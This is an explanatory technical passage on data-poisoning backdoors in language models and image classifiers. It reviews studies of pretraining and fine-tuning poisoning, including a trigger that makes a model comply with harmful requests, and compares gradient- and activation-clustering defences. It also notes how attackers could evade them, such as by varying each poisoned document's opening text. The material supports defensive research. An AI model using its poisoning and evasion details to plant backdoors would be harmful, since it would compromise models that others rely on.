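Language models are trained on far larger datasets, and an attack can work by poisoning only a tiny share of the data. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues published tests on 72 models trained from scratch. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters from an ordinary public text, then had the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. The backdoor made the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

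The attack worked on all four sizes of model with 250 such documents, but 100 were not enough. The researchers counted an attack as successful if perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, rose by 50 after the trigger. With 250 documents, the rises were above 200 at the end of training.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 260 billion that the largest model learned from. If clean documents are about as long as the poisoned ones, the same percentage applies to documents, and the approximate k-means condition (a · D² > 0.64 · s²) gives the distance needed to separate them:

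| Dataset | Share poisoned | Distance k-means would need |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 13 billion parameters | 0.00016% | 630s |
| Pretraining, 600 million parameters | 0.0035% | 135s |
| 250 poisoned among 100,000 fine-tuning examples | 0.25% | 16s |
| 250 poisoned among 5,000 fine-tuning examples | 5% | 3.6s |

(The fine-tuning rows are illustrations.)

In the digit experiments, the distances were probably between images of 2s and images of 5s. A two-way split of a pretraining dataset would therefore divide the data by some ordinary difference, such as language or subject, and leave the poison mixed in with one half.

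Dividing the documents by subject first would help only if it gathered the poisoned ones in a few groups. An attacker can prevent that by opening each poisoned document with a different public text, as Souly and colleagues did.

The defender also needs a model that has learned the backdoor. A 600-million-parameter model would take less compute to train than the full one, but the 12 billion tokens normally used to train a model of that size would be under 5% of the large dataset and contain only about 12 of the 250 poisoned documents. The defender would therefore have to train the smaller model on the whole dataset.

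False alarms would matter less than usual, since a developer could probably discard 1% of a pretraining dataset without much harm. The defender would also not have to find every poisoned document. Removing 150 of the 250 would leave 100, which did not produce a working backdoor in these tests, although an attacker could respond by posting more.

Fine-tuning datasets are small enough for clustering to be practical. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when the requests contained a trigger. Attack success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Clustering can therefore detect the same attack much more easily in a small dataset than in a large one.

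### Clustering gradients instead of activations

In *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024; not the group that developed BackdoorBench) tried to cluster fine-tuning data without class labels. They first applied CUBE to the language model Llama-2-7B, using four question-and-answer datasets in which 10% of the examples were poisoned. CUBE found every poisoned example in all twelve tests, but its F1 scores imply that it also discarded between 10% and 66% of the clean examples.

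Their plots suggest why. The clean examples formed two distant clusters, and so did the poisoned ones. Without labels, a rule that keeps only the largest cluster discards many clean examples.

Their own method, GraCeFul, clusters gradients. An example's gradient describes how training on it would change the model's weights. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, give the formula for the final weight matrix, which turns activations into a score for each token in the vocabulary:

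G = Σ (p_t − e_t) h_tᵀ over the tokens t

Here h_t is the activation vector at position t, p_t is the list of probabilities the model gives to every possible next token, and e_t is a list with 1 for the token that actually follows and 0 for all others. The sum has the same dimensions however long the text is, which solves the problem of having one activation vector per token. It also includes information about the answer. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 90%, the error for that token is 0.1. If the answer contains an unexpected "click" that the model gave a probability of 1%, the error is 0.99, so that word has much more influence on the gradient.

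GraCeFul applies a cosine transform to each gradient, keeps the lowest-frequency 1/64 of the result and compresses it to 32 numbers with PCA. It has no substitute for class labels, so it then treats the whole dataset as one class, divides it into two clusters and deletes the smaller one.

GraCeFul's F1 scores were above 99% on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, WebQA, it missed about 40 of 340 poisoned examples, but the attack still never succeeded after fine-tuning. K-means also stopped every attack on the one dataset where Wu and colleagues compared clustering algorithms, so the improvement over CUBE probably comes from using gradients.

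Deleting the smaller of two clusters has the same weaknesses here as in image classifiers. Zhao and colleagues found that the F1 scores of both GraCeFul and CUBE fell to 50% or less when poison made up more than half of the data. They also ran the methods on unpoisoned data and measured how much each one discarded:

| Dataset | CUBE | GraCeFul | GradSentry |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 20.6% | 47.5% | 10.6% |
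| FreebaseQA | 33.8% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| CoQA | 43.2% | 22.4% | 0.1% |
| NQ | 8.8% | 8.3% | 0.6% |

GradSentry, their own detector, scores each example separately. It breaks the gradient matrix into independent patterns and measures how evenly their strengths σ are spread, using the 16 strongest:

p_j = σ_j / Σ σ

score = −Σ p_j log p_j / log 16

The score is 0 if one pattern accounts for the whole gradient and 1 if all 16 are equally strong. GradSentry looks for a dip in the distribution between low and high scores and flags the examples above it. If there is no clear dip, it uses a cut-off of 0.7. It found every poisoned example at poison rates from 1% to 90%.

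Zhao and colleagues suggest that poisoned examples score higher because the model must learn both the ordinary answer and the trigger from them. But answer length could also explain much of the difference, since every poisoned answer in these tests was made longer than the original by an extra sentence telling the user to click a link. Each token adds at most one pattern to the gradient. If fine-tuning counts only errors in the answer, as is common, a two-token answer cannot score above 0.25, while a gradient with eight equally strong patterns scores 0.75.

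That sentence also limits what the GraCeFul results can show. Both methods compute the gradients before fine-tuning, when the model has not yet learned the backdoor, so they cannot detect a learned response to the trigger. They probably detect the unexpected link instead. A text search for repeated endings would have found the same examples. A much harder test would use poisoned answers that differ from one another and are no longer than clean ones, such as varied replies to harmful requests.

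### Training on a stream of tasks

Some models keep learning as new data arrives, and poisoned data can enter at any stage. *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studied image classifiers that receive a few classes at a time and cannot return to earlier images. CIFAR-100, for instance, is split into ten tasks of ten classes each. A frozen, pretrained vision transformer supplies the activations, and each task adds a small network on top.

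Their purification step is similar to activation clustering. For each class, it scales the activation vectors to length 1 and splits them into two clusters with k-means. It then treats the tighter cluster as suspect, whatever its size, because images that share a trigger should resemble one another more than ordinary images do.

It leaves a class whole if the smaller cluster holds more than 35% of the images and the class is at most 1.5 times the median size. The second condition helps when there is a lot of poison, because relabelling images makes the target class larger. If an attacker poisons a random 5% of the images in a ten-class CIFAR-100 task, the target class grows from 500 images to about 725 and the others shrink to about 475, a ratio of 1.53. An even split in such a class would still count as suspicious, but would not under the 35% cut-off alone.

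In the main experiments, 5% of each task was poisoned. These are averages over three training runs on CIFAR-100 with the *BadNets* patch:

| Version | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No purification or label correction | 89.9% | 27.5% |
| Purification only | 91.4% | 0.14% |
| Purification and label correction | 91.2% | 0.08% |

Label correction relabels suspect images and returns them to the training set if their gradients resemble those of the new class. It looks far more important in a separate step-by-step experiment, where purification alone gave an accuracy of 55.7% and an attack success rate of 3.2%. Accuracy exceeded 90% only after Lin and colleagues added label correction. The versions also chose a network for each test image differently, but this had little effect on accuracy once label correction was on. It is therefore unclear how many clean images the purification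 step discards.

The fixed transformer has never trained on the poison, so it has not learned to respond strongly to a small white patch. Clustering its activations can still separate corrupted-label poison, because a picture of a frog labelled "ship" still produces the activations of a frog, but clean-label poison would probably stay among the clean images. Poison from nine different classes might also be more spread out than the clean images, in which case the method would discard the wrong cluster.

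Some poisoned images may never have reached the clustering step, because the method automatically flags as suspect any image whose label does not belong to the current task. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, Lin and colleagues used the same target label in all five tasks, although only the first task included that class. In the other four tasks, checking the labels was enough to find every poisoned image.
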